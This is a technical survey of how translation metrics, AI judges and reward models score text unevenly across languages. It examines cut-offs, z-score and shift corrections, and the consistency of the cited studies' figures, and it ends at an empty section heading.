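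COMET, xCOMET and MetricX are language models trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET turns the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, then calculates a score from all three. xCOMET also marks where the errors are. MetricX predicts penalty points from 0 to 25, so a lower score is better.

Many of the human ratings come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which people mark every error and classify its type and severity. WMT (2025), an annual machine translation conference, deducts 25 points for an untranslated segment, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Because the deductions are the same in every language, researchers treat MQM scores as roughly comparable between languages.

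COMET scores have no fixed meaning. In *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022), one system scored 104.9 with the 2020 version of COMET, while no system scored above 15.9 with any of four other versions. Even an excellent translation could score below zero. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), updating the COMET software changed one system's score from 0.911 to 0.862 in Chinese and from 0.796 to 0.837 in German, although the translations and the COMET model were the same. The gap between the two languages shrank from 0.115 to 0.025.

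### Building translations of equal quality

*XQ-MEval* starts from 102 English sentences in FLORES and their professional translations into Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese. The researchers made flawed versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o inserted one major error at a time into a good translation. It added information, left something out, changed the meaning or left a phrase in English. With one error of each type in each half of the sentence, a translation could have up to eight flawed versions.
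2. Native speakers rejected any version in which the error did not change the meaning or in which GPT-4o had also altered the rest of the sentence. They kept at least 92% of the possible versions in every language.
3. A program combined errors that did not overlap, which produced translations with one to five major errors. Under MQM, these lose 5 to 25 points.

Two native speakers checked each version in six of the languages and agreed at least 96% of the time. Sinhala, Lao and Vietnamese had only one checker each.

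The researchers then scored the translations with nine metrics, using the original professional translations as references. These are the averages for three of the metrics:

| Language | COMET, 1 error | COMET, 5 errors | xCOMET, 1 error | xCOMET, 5 errors | MetricX, 1 error | MetricX, 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 90.4 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 37.7 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| French | 86.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 30.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
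| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Indonesian | 91.7 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 36.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Japanese | 92.6 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 31.9 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 87.2 | 66.5 | 86.1 | 37.8 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Vietnamese | 89.8 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
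| Coefficient of variation | 2.51% | 7.61% | 9.95% | 28.67% | 22.80% | 24.03% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the nine languages' scores divided by their mean. For COMET at one error, it is 2.25 / 89.6, or 2.5%. If a metric scored all languages alike, the coefficient would be close to zero at every number of errors.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean helps compare metrics with different scales, but it can mislead about how a cut-off would behave, because a cut-off is set in points. Between one error and five, xCOMET's coefficient almost triples, mostly because its mean falls from 80 to 34, while its standard deviation grows only from 8.0 to 9.8 points. MetricX's coefficient hardly changes, but its mean and standard deviation both triple. COMET's scores for different languages move further apart on either measure.

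### One cut-off for nine languages

If a developer accepts translations with a COMET score of at least 80, the average Sinhala translation with four major errors passes, at 82.8, while the average French one with three fails, at 74.5. An xCOMET cut-off of 70 would accept German with three errors and reject Lao with one. A MetricX limit of 5 penalty points would accept German with five errors and reject Lao with two.

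The gaps between languages change with quality, so a fixed correction for each language would not remove them. At one error, German scores 5.1 points below Sinhala on COMET. Adding 5.1 points to every German score would close that gap but leave one of about 10 points at five errors, because each further error lowers the score more in German than in Sinhala. In the measurement invariance formula, both the starting level and the response to quality differ between languages.

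COMETKiwi-22, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, had the most consistent scores of the nine metrics at five errors, with a coefficient of variation of 3.8%. Consistent scores are not necessarily accurate, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) found that COMETKiwi-22 agreed with human ratings less well than COMET did.

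According to the same report, trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into lower-resource languages. xCOMET did so for Lao and Sinhala, for which developers had no MQM ratings to train on. But they had none for Indonesian or Vietnamese either, and xCOMET scored those languages about the same as Chinese and French. COMET gave Sinhala some of its highest scores. A developer therefore cannot predict the direction of the bias from the amount of training data alone.

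### Correcting the scores with a mean and a standard deviation

*XQ-MEval* proposes replacing each score with a z-score, its distance from the language's mean in standard deviations:

z = (score − mean for the language) / standard deviation for the language

In an invented example, calibration texts have a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 8 in language A, and a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12 in language B. A developer uses a cut-off of 76 in A, which is a z-score of (76 − 80) / 8, or −0.5. The matching cut-off in B is 70 − 0.5 × 12, or 64. A translation into B that scores 66 now passes, while one into A that scores 74 still fails, although its raw score is higher.

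FineWeb2's MeanStd method does the same with web pages of unknown quality. *XQ-MEval* instead calculated each mean and standard deviation from equal numbers of translations at each error count from zero to five, so every language had the same mix.

To test the correction, they assembled ten imaginary translation systems of known quality, each covering all nine languages, and ranked them by average metric score. They also ranked individual translations, and compared each ranking with the known order using Kendall's rank correlation.

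| Metric | Systems, raw | Systems, z-score | Single translations, raw | Single translations, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| MetricX | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Ten systems form 45 pairs, so COMET's gain of 0.04 means it put about one more pair in the right order. The gains were statistically significant, but they may be overstated because the means and standard deviations came from the same dataset as the test. On real 2024 translations into German and Spanish, using z-scores raised the correlation between COMETKiwi-23 and human rankings of the systems only from 0.45 to 0.47.

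The correction may help more with a cut-off than these modest gains suggest. Every imaginary system translated into all nine languages, so a metric that scored Sinhala too high did so for all ten systems, and much of the bias cancelled out in the ranking. It would not cancel out this way with a cut-off. The researchers did not report acceptance rates, which would have shown how much the correction helps in that case.

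### When the translations really are worse

A developer who wants z-scores for a language outside *XQ-MEval* has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from other translations, whose quality may differ. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026) examined 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages. Annotators found no errors in the Malayalam and Hindi translations of one sentence about hydrogen ions, but COMET gave the Malayalam 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0. That gap is a strong reason to correct the scores.

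The averages are harder to interpret. The last column, calculated from the counts in the study, gives the share of translations that annotators put in the two most severe of five error grades:

| Language | Average COMET score | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 16% |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 53% |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 28% |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 66% |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 61% |

The two languages with the lowest COMET scores also have the most severe errors, so their low scores may be partly justified. But Tamil scores almost the same as Gujarati despite having more than three times the share of severe errors. Different people rated each language, and some may have been stricter than others.

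Salvin and Hingmire attribute much of the gap to script. Hindi and Marathi use Devanagari, and the other three languages each have their own script. When the researchers converted the translations to Latin letters, the gap between Gujarati and Hindi shrank from 14.0 points to 2.3. But COMET also became worse at distinguishing good translations from bad ones in both languages. A less sensitive metric would show a smaller gap even if the Hindi translations really were worse.

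Their correction goes further than a z-score by replacing each score with the score at the same rank in a distribution shared by all the languages. This makes the average and spread almost identical across languages. Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge that it would also erase a real difference in quality. Applying it to the table above would make the Gujarati and Hindi translations look equally good.

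### What rescaling cannot change

Z-scores cannot fix a poor ranking within a language, because they keep the scores in the same order. The same is true of any correction that always maps a higher score to a higher score, and of a new cut-off for a detector.

Salvin and Hingmire showed this on the versions in Latin letters, assuming that people would rate them the same as the originals. The average correlation between COMET and human ratings within a language was 0.56 for the original scripts and 0.31 for Latin letters. Using a z-score for each language reduced the average difference between the two sets of scores from 7.9 points to 0.6. It also raised the correlation across all five languages combined from 0.16 to 0.30, but the average correlation within a language stayed at 0.31.

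Poor ranking was also the larger problem in the WMT comparison, which covered 16 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues checked how often metrics agreed with people about which of two translations of the same text was better. Averaged over the 14 pairs with references, chrF agreed 55.4% of the time, COMET 53.9% and MetricX-25 53.0%. Rescaling COMET's scores by rank for each language pair left its agreement at 53.9%, as expected, because both translations in a comparison were into the same language.

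Surprisingly, chrF, which only counts characters, did better than trained metrics. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages. Some developers had also tuned their translation systems to score well on trained metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET's agreement with human judgments of whole systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while chrF's stayed at 0.79.

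They also looked for the cut-off at which each metric best identified catastrophic translations, which people had rated below 10 out of 100. The results are F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms:

| Language | COMET | Second human annotator | Baseline that uses only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| Serbian | 42% | 86% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 30% | 78% | 18% |

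In Egyptian Arabic, COMET did little better than a baseline that did not use the translation. A common fault was using the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Fluent translations can have this fault, and even with the best cut-off, COMET missed many of them or flagged many acceptable translations.

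### Were the errors really equal?

The evidence from *XQ-MEval* depends on five major errors being equally bad in every language. MQM deducts 5 points for each, but mistranslations can range from trivial to serious enough to ruin a sentence. GPT-4o chose different phrases to damage in each language, and native speakers checked only whether each error changed the meaning, not whether it was as serious as the errors in other languages.

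At five errors, COMET gave German the lowest score of the nine languages and Sinhala the highest, while xCOMET did the reverse. More serious errors in German can't explain both results, because every good metric should then have scored German low. At least one of the metrics is therefore biased.

A more serious limitation for studying fluency is that all four error types concern meaning. Together they account for 46.3% of the errors in existing MQM data. The researchers chose them because they are easier to compare between languages than errors such as a wrong case ending, which is possible in German but not in Chinese. The dataset therefore cannot show whether COMET penalizes clumsy grammar equally in German and Sinhala.

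The researchers also did not hold fluency constant. They told the native speakers to accept an omission even if it made the sentence unreadable, as long as the rest of the wording was unchanged. Removing a phrase may break the grammar in one language and leave a smooth sentence in another, yet each version would count as having one error. Annotators also reported that some combinations of errors looked unnatural.

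Apart from the inserted errors, each translation was a copy of its reference. This favours metrics based on overlap, because a good real translation can be worded differently from the reference. With one error, scores from the study's version of BLEU, which counts pieces of words, varied by only 1.5% between languages. That is weak evidence of how BLEU behaves on real translations, where correct words with different endings also fail to match. The researchers did find support for the broader finding in real translations into German and Russian, where xCOMET in particular gave different scores to translations that people had rated as similar in quality.

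### xCOMET as a fluency score

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested xCOMET against human ratings of fluency itself. They studied detoxification, in which a system rewrites an abusive message politely while keeping its meaning. Earlier evaluations had measured fluency with chrF, by comparing the system's version with one written by a person. Protasov and colleagues instead used xCOMET without further training, treating the abusive message as the original, the system's version as the translation and the human version as the reference.

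The human ratings covered 16,600 rewritten messages from 20 systems, in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. Native speakers answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether each text was intelligible and grammatical. A rewritten message counted as fluent if it scored at least as well as the abusive original.

The correlation between chrF and these ratings was close to zero in seven of the nine languages, all except Amharic and Russian. chrF failed in English too, so the problem did not come from applying the metric to languages other than English. chrF penalizes fluent rewrites that use different words from the reference. The xCOMET models did better than chrF overall, and the largest version and a compressed one called xCOMET-lite did best in most languages.

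Comparisons between xCOMET-lite and AI judges gave less uniform results. xCOMET-lite matched human fluency ratings clearly better in Amharic, Chinese and English. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, the latter with a few examples in its prompt, did better in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. On a second set of Russian messages, GPT-4.1 mini and xCOMET-lite were about equal, so the best choice can depend on the texts as well as the language.

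These correlations may overstate how well xCOMET measures fluency alone. Its developers trained it to find translation errors, including errors of meaning, and a garbled sentence often has errors in both grammar and meaning. Protasov and colleagues suggest that xCOMET-lite captures both qualities. It might therefore give a low score to a fluent message whose meaning differs from the original. The human rating is also relative to the original, so a badly written message counts as fluent if the abusive one was just as badly written.

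The study compared scores only within each language, so it shows how well xCOMET ranks texts, but not whether a given score means the same thing in German as in Hindi. The *XQ-MEval* averages can't be used to calibrate scores across languages here, because they come from translations with errors in meaning. To set cut-offs for polite rewrites in nine languages, a developer would need native speakers to rate a sample in each language on an absolute scale.

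## AI judges and reward models: one cut-off applied to 23 languages

Translation metrics score a translation against the original text, which a chatbot's answer usually doesn't have. Developers therefore score these answers with AI judges or reward models, which need only the question and the answer. They often apply the same cut-off to every language.

Zhou and colleagues gave eight of these evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, and languages with less text online tended to score higher. A single cut-off therefore accepted far more answers in some languages than in others, although the evaluators usually identified the better of two answers.

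### Four judges and four reward models

The English texts came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The texts in the other 22 languages came from its translated version, M-RewardBench. The prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, with 100 prompts per category in each language. The researchers scored only the worse response to each prompt because these scores varied more.

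The four AI judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, the only one trained specifically to evaluate text in many languages. Their instructions, translated into the language of each response, asked for a quality score from 1 to 5 but did not define quality. The four reward models received only the prompt and the response. Reward models have no common scale, so the researchers standardized their scores before averaging them. These are the averages for 11 of the languages:

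| Language | AI judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the shift as 0.4 to 0.5 points and name Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic as high-scoring languages, but Greek scored at least as high as Hebrew and Arabic with both kinds of evaluator. The gap between languages could be larger for a single judge than for the average. On chat prompts, for example, M-Prometheus gave Hindi 3.75 and Italian 2.59.

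The order of the languages also depended on the task and the evaluator. On safety prompts, the judges scored Hebrew and Arabic slightly below English. Two reward models built on the same version of Llama had a correlation of 0.59 between their average scores for each language, but some other pairs of evaluators had almost no correlation. The evaluators agreed more about which languages scored highest and lowest than about the full order.

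The researchers measured resource level by each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl. This share had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the reward models' scores, so languages with fewer pages usually scored higher. The relationship was weaker for the judges. All 23 languages have at least a moderate amount of digital text, so the result may not extend to languages such as Yoruba, which have much less.

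### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Developers usually test evaluators by pairwise accuracy, which compares two responses in the same language. If a language adds a constant amount to every score, that amount cancels out:

(quality of A + language shift) − (quality of B + language shift) = quality of A − quality of B

An evaluator could add two points to every Hindi score and still have perfect pairwise accuracy in Hindi, but more Hindi responses would pass a cut-off.

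A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B shows what this means in practice. For safety prompts, the researchers set one cut-off at the median score for all languages, so about half of all responses passed:

| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

The filter let through about two-thirds of the worse responses in Ukrainian but under a quarter in English, a difference of 44 percentage points. For example, one prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse response accepted the premise, while the better one challenged it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

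A stricter cut-off would not necessarily help. If scores in both languages were normally distributed with the same spread, acceptance rates of 23% for English and 67% for Ukrainian would put the Ukrainian average about 1.2 standard deviations higher. A cut-off that accepted 5% of the English responses would then accept about 32% of the Ukrainian ones. The gap would shrink from 44 to 27 percentage points, but the Ukrainian rate would be more than six times the English rate, compared with about three times at the median.

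For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43 points on harder chat prompts, 37 on safety, 34 on chat and 20 on reasoning. These figures appear to be averages over the four models, which would explain how Skywork's gap on safety could be larger than any of them. The gap may be smallest for reasoning because those prompts involve mathematics and code, which change less in translation.

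Averaged over languages for chat and safety, pairwise accuracy ranged from 80% to 91%, and only one of the eight evaluators exceeded 90%, the figure that the paper's summary says accuracy was above. One reward model chose the better Hebrew chat response only 56% of the time, barely above chance, so a pairwise test would have revealed that problem. But even among results with accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

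Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two newer judges:

| Judge | Task | Range of language averages | Rank correlation with resource level | Acceptance gap | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Harder chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew |
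| Qwen3-32B | Harder chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek |

English was among the three lowest-scoring languages in all four tests. Qwen3-32B had the larger gaps even though it reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone does not remove the shift. Both models date from 2025, and the study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does uncertainty make an evaluator lenient?

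Zhou and colleagues propose that an evaluator applies a looser standard in languages where its uncertainty is higher, such as Hindi. This could raise scores in languages with less training text, even though language models usually perform worse in them. They measured uncertainty as the total negative log-likelihood of each response, given the prompt, under the language model from which each reward model was built.

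Languages with a higher average NLL received higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 for all the reward models together and ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models, though the lowest value was not statistically significant.

However, the NLL figures may not measure uncertainty well. For one Llama-based model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was about 34 in both. The total therefore depended almost entirely on the number of tokens, and the correlation could mean that reward models favour texts with more tokens. An average of 34 is also implausibly high. Even a model that gave each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would average only about 11.8, so the calculation may contain an error.

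Uncertainty can also be measured without token probabilities. For two of the AI judges, Qwen and Llama, the researchers sampled five judgments of each response, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy ranges from 0, when all five judgments match, to ln 5 (1.61), when all five differ. Across languages, the rank correlation between entropy and scores was 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama. This supports a link between uncertainty and leniency, but a shortage of training text could cause both.

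To find out whether uncertainty accounts for the whole shift, they fitted a regression:

score = a + b × NLL + language effect + noise

Adding the language effect significantly improved the predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and task, so NLL alone does not explain the shift. For the Llama-based Skywork model on harder chat prompts, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and language explained another 19.1%.

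Uncertainty should also raise scores within a language, so the most surprising Hindi responses should score higher than other Hindi responses. But on harder chat prompts, responses with higher NLL scored significantly higher in all 23 languages under one reward model and significantly lower in all 23 under another.

A simpler explanation is that evaluators miss more faults in languages they handle less well. The study scored only the worse responses, so a missed fault would raise the score. The reward models' scores also varied most in English (standard deviation 5.9) and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi (4.7), which would fit with the models responding less to differences in quality there. Scoring the better responses too would help test this, because general leniency would raise their scores as well, while missed faults would leave them about the same.

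In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had judges score reference answers in 27 languages, written by people and mostly good. The judges gave no consistent advantage to the 18 lowest-resource languages, all African. English averaged 0.10 points higher than these languages with one English prompt and 0.13 points lower with another. This weakly supports the idea that judges miss faults, because the texts differed between languages and many scores were close to the maximum.

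### Were the translations equally good?

Responses with the same meaning can differ in fluency after translation. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) report that they translated the benchmark with Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the researchers removed prompts that had several errors or depended on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Zhou and colleagues instead describe the benchmark as the work of professional human translators.

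They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which response was better in a sample of pairs. After the researchers filtered the data and corrected some labels, the speakers agreed with the benchmark on 94% to 98% of the pairs. So the better response had usually stayed better, but the check did not measure how natural either response sounded.

If Google Translate's Hindi is worse than its French, a sound evaluator should score the Hindi lower. Poor translation would therefore make Hindi's higher scores harder to justify, unless the evaluators are biased toward machine-translated wording.

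*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that GPT-4o favours machine back-translations over human-written text more often in lower-resource languages. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back again. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between the human-written text and its back-translation for 200 examples in each of 30 languages. They showed every pair in both orders, and the finding covers only the choices that stayed the same in both.

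A similar preference could explain part of the shift in M-RewardBench, where all the text except the English was translated. If so, the higher scores for Hindi might shrink on text originally written in Hindi. Gureja and colleagues did not test human translations, so their data cannot separate a bias towards a language from a bias towards translated wording.

The judges' translated instructions are another possible cause. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions but kept the texts the same, the average score rose by 0.83 points with Gemma 3 as the judge and fell by 0.32 with Aya Expanse. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the score fell by 0.74 in French, more than the whole shift between languages in Zhou and colleagues' study. But it also fell by 0.78 in Persian, which scored high in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the instructions do not explain the order of the languages. They also cannot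 explain the reward models' scores, since those models received no instructions.

The acceptance gaps show that one cut-off for overall quality or safety can fail across languages. None of these scores measures fluency alone, so a fluency score from the same evaluators might shift between languages by a different amount.

### How often a judge agrees with itself

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether models judge the same answer consistently across languages. They gave five models reference answers from five tasks. The tasks covered 25 languages in total, and each task had the same content in all of its languages. Following English instructions, the models judged each answer as correct or incorrect and, separately, graded it from 1 to 5.

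They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. Here each language version counts as a rater, although the same model makes all the judgments:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two language versions of the same answer get the same verdict. Chance agreement is how often they would match if the judge gave verdicts at random, with each verdict kept at its overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

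Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Kappa can be low even when verdicts nearly always match, so these values may exaggerate how inconsistent the judges are. For example, GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the answers to one set of questions correct. At that rate, two language versions would get the same verdict by chance about 95.5% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²). They actually got the same verdict about 96% of the time, so kappa was only 0.14.

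GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54, on a set of summaries. It accepted 65.6% of them, so chance agreement was about 55% and observed agreement about 79%. GPT-3.5's observed agreement was much higher, at 96%. Mehrabi and colleagues also found kappa values close to zero on reference answers, even though observed agreement was substantial.

Some of the inconsistency was real. Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6% of a set of reference translations and had a kappa of 0.15, so it gave two versions of the same text the same verdict about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

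Kappa also does not show which language a judge favours, so it cannot confirm or rule out the leniency that Zhou and colleagues describe. A judge that graded every Hindi answer one point higher than its English version could have a low kappa even if it ranked the answers perfectly in both languages.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on one task from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu found that a majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests, but more consistent than the best in only two. A vote also cannot remove a bias that most of the models share.

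### Correcting the scores

Zhou and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts each language's shift from its scores:

shift = language's average score − average score over all languages

corrected score = score − shift

Shifting each language's scores has the same effect as giving each language its own cut-off. It reduced the reward models' average acceptance gap from 33.4 points to 11.6. The shifts make the language averages equal by construction, and the researchers tested the correction on the same responses they used to calculate the shifts, so it may work less well on new text.

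The remaining gap partly reflects differences in the spread of scores, which subtracting a constant cannot change. Some responses also scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Chance may matter too, since by a rough estimate it could produce a gap of around 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages with 100 responses each.

Cut-offs for each language also depend on identifying the language, which is unreliable for mixed-language text.

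Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a different correction that uses scores from several judges. It removes only the part of a shift that is specific to one judge:

judge's own shift = judge's average in the language − judge's overall average − all judges' average in the language + overall average

Suppose judge A averages 3.0 in English and 3.5 in Hindi, while judge B averages 3.4 and 4.1. Judge B's own shift in Hindi is its Hindi score (4.1) minus its average across both languages (3.75), minus the Hindi average across both judges (3.8), plus the overall average (3.5), which equals 0.05. After correction, both judges still score Hindi 0.6 points above English, because the method cannot detect a shift they share. It would therefore leave much of any leniency that most evaluators share.

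Detecting a shared shift requires an outside reference, such as ratings by native speakers. According to Mahmood and colleagues, an earlier study by Hada and colleagues compared multilingual evaluators with 20,000 native-speaker judgments and found that the evaluators gave scores that were too high. This supports the idea that some high scores reflect leniency. Setting a fluency cut-off, however, would require native speakers to rate fluency separately from helpfulness and safety.

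There is little research on AI judges in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on AI judges in a large archive of language-technology research, but only 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, so they could not have used Mahmood and colleagues' correction.

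## Ranking models by fluency in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Finding which of several models writes the best Finnish requires less from an AI judge than applying a cut-off, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Developers may also want to know whether a ranking from one language holds in another, so they don't have to test every model in every language.

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that fluency measures calibrated on English can rank models in other languages. An AI judge scored six models in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, three related languages with many case endings. It ranked the models by fluency in nearly the same order in each language, but gave them lower scores in Estonian.

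### Six models and one judge

Each model wrote both sides of conversations between a customer and a support agent. An English prompt specified the language and details such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. The researchers drew these details from the same lists for every language and included English conversations for comparison.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. It rated grammar and readability from 0 to 4, and coherence and fluency from 0 to 3. A fluency score of 3 meant that native speakers could have written the messages, while a 2 allowed for one or two odd wordings or grammar mistakes. The scale therefore covers naturalness as well as grammar. These are the average fluency scores:

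| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.29 | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.92 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.17 | 1.82 | 1.78 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.06 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 2.95 |
| Command-R | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 2.94 |

The models rank in the same order in the first three languages. With 100 dialogues per model, a difference of less than about 0.13 could be chance, and some of the gaps are that small. Mixtral and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, are effectively tied. But the broad grouping is clear, with GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of Llama 3.3 70B and the other three well behind.

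Grammar and readability gave the same order, apart from a tie for first place on readability in Estonian. This agreement adds little evidence, because the judge gave all the scores in response to one prompt and may have formed a single overall impression. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might score too close together to rank, as these six already do in English.

### Kendall's tau

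Chung and Freienthal measured how stable the rankings were with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D in Estonian and A, C, B, D in Finnish. Five of the six pairs of models are in the same order in both languages, and only B and C are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Six models form 15 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.13.

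For fluency, the reported tau was 0.82 between Estonian and Finnish, 0.70 between Estonian and Hungarian, and 0.88 between Finnish and Hungarian. The averages in the table would give a tau of 1. The reported values may be lower because the researchers resampled the dialogues, which would often swap the order of models that are nearly tied.

The paper gives both 0.70 and 0.62 as the lowest tau for grammar, readability and fluency. The 0.70 figure is correct for pairs of Finno-Ugric languages, the family that includes Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The 0.62 figure is for fluency between Finnish and English, but tau was lower for fluency between Hungarian and English (0.51) and for grammar between Finnish and English (0.46).

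Chung and Freienthal conclude that coherence rankings, unlike fluency rankings, did not hold across languages, with tau around or below zero. However, their figures are inconsistent. Between Finnish and Hungarian, tau is −0.17 in the main text but 0.28 in the detailed results. Ranking the models by average coherence score also gives nearly the same order in each language. From Estonian to Finnish, only GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places, with scores between 2.97 and 2.99, which would give a tau of 0.87. The conclusion about coherence is therefore less well supported than the conclusion about fluency.

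Another test shows more clearly that the order of models can change between languages. The judge had to infer the prompt's settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, from each dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini came first in Estonian, with an accuracy of 0.62, but joint fourth in Finnish, with 0.34.

### The same order but different acceptance rates

If a developer required an average fluency score of 2.4, Claude Sonnet 4 would pass in Finnish (2.45) and Hungarian (2.47) but fail in Estonian (2.29). GPT-4.1-mini would pass and fail in the same languages. With a cut-off of 1.5, five of the six models would pass in Finnish and Hungarian, but only three in Estonian.

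The judge gave whole-number scores, and the reported standard deviations suggest that nearly all dialogues by the top two models scored 2 or 3, so the averages give an estimate of the share that scored 3. A developer who accepted only those dialogues would keep about 29% of Claude Sonnet 4's in Estonian, 45% in Finnish and 47% in Hungarian. For GPT-4.1-mini, the shares would be about 35%, 56% and 66%.

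These data cannot show whether the judge was harsher on Estonian or the Estonian dialogues were worse. Each model wrote new dialogues in each language, and their quality may have differed even though the settings were identical. Estonian has about a fifth as many speakers as Finnish, so the models had probably learned from less Estonian text than Finnish.

The drop from Finnish to Estonian also differs between models. Llama 3.1 8B falls by 0.75 points and Command-R by only 0.09. If the judge took a fixed amount off every Estonian score, both would have fallen equally. Some of the difference may therefore come from the models, although Command-R had less room to fall because its Finnish score was already low.

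Chung and Freienthal argue that the quality was comparable because a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 for every model and language. But this measure compares a model's dialogues with one another within the same language, so a high value shows that the Estonian dialogues resemble each other, but not whether they are as good as the Finnish ones. They acknowledge elsewhere that quality may vary with how well each model knows the language.

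### Vocabulary diversity and repetition

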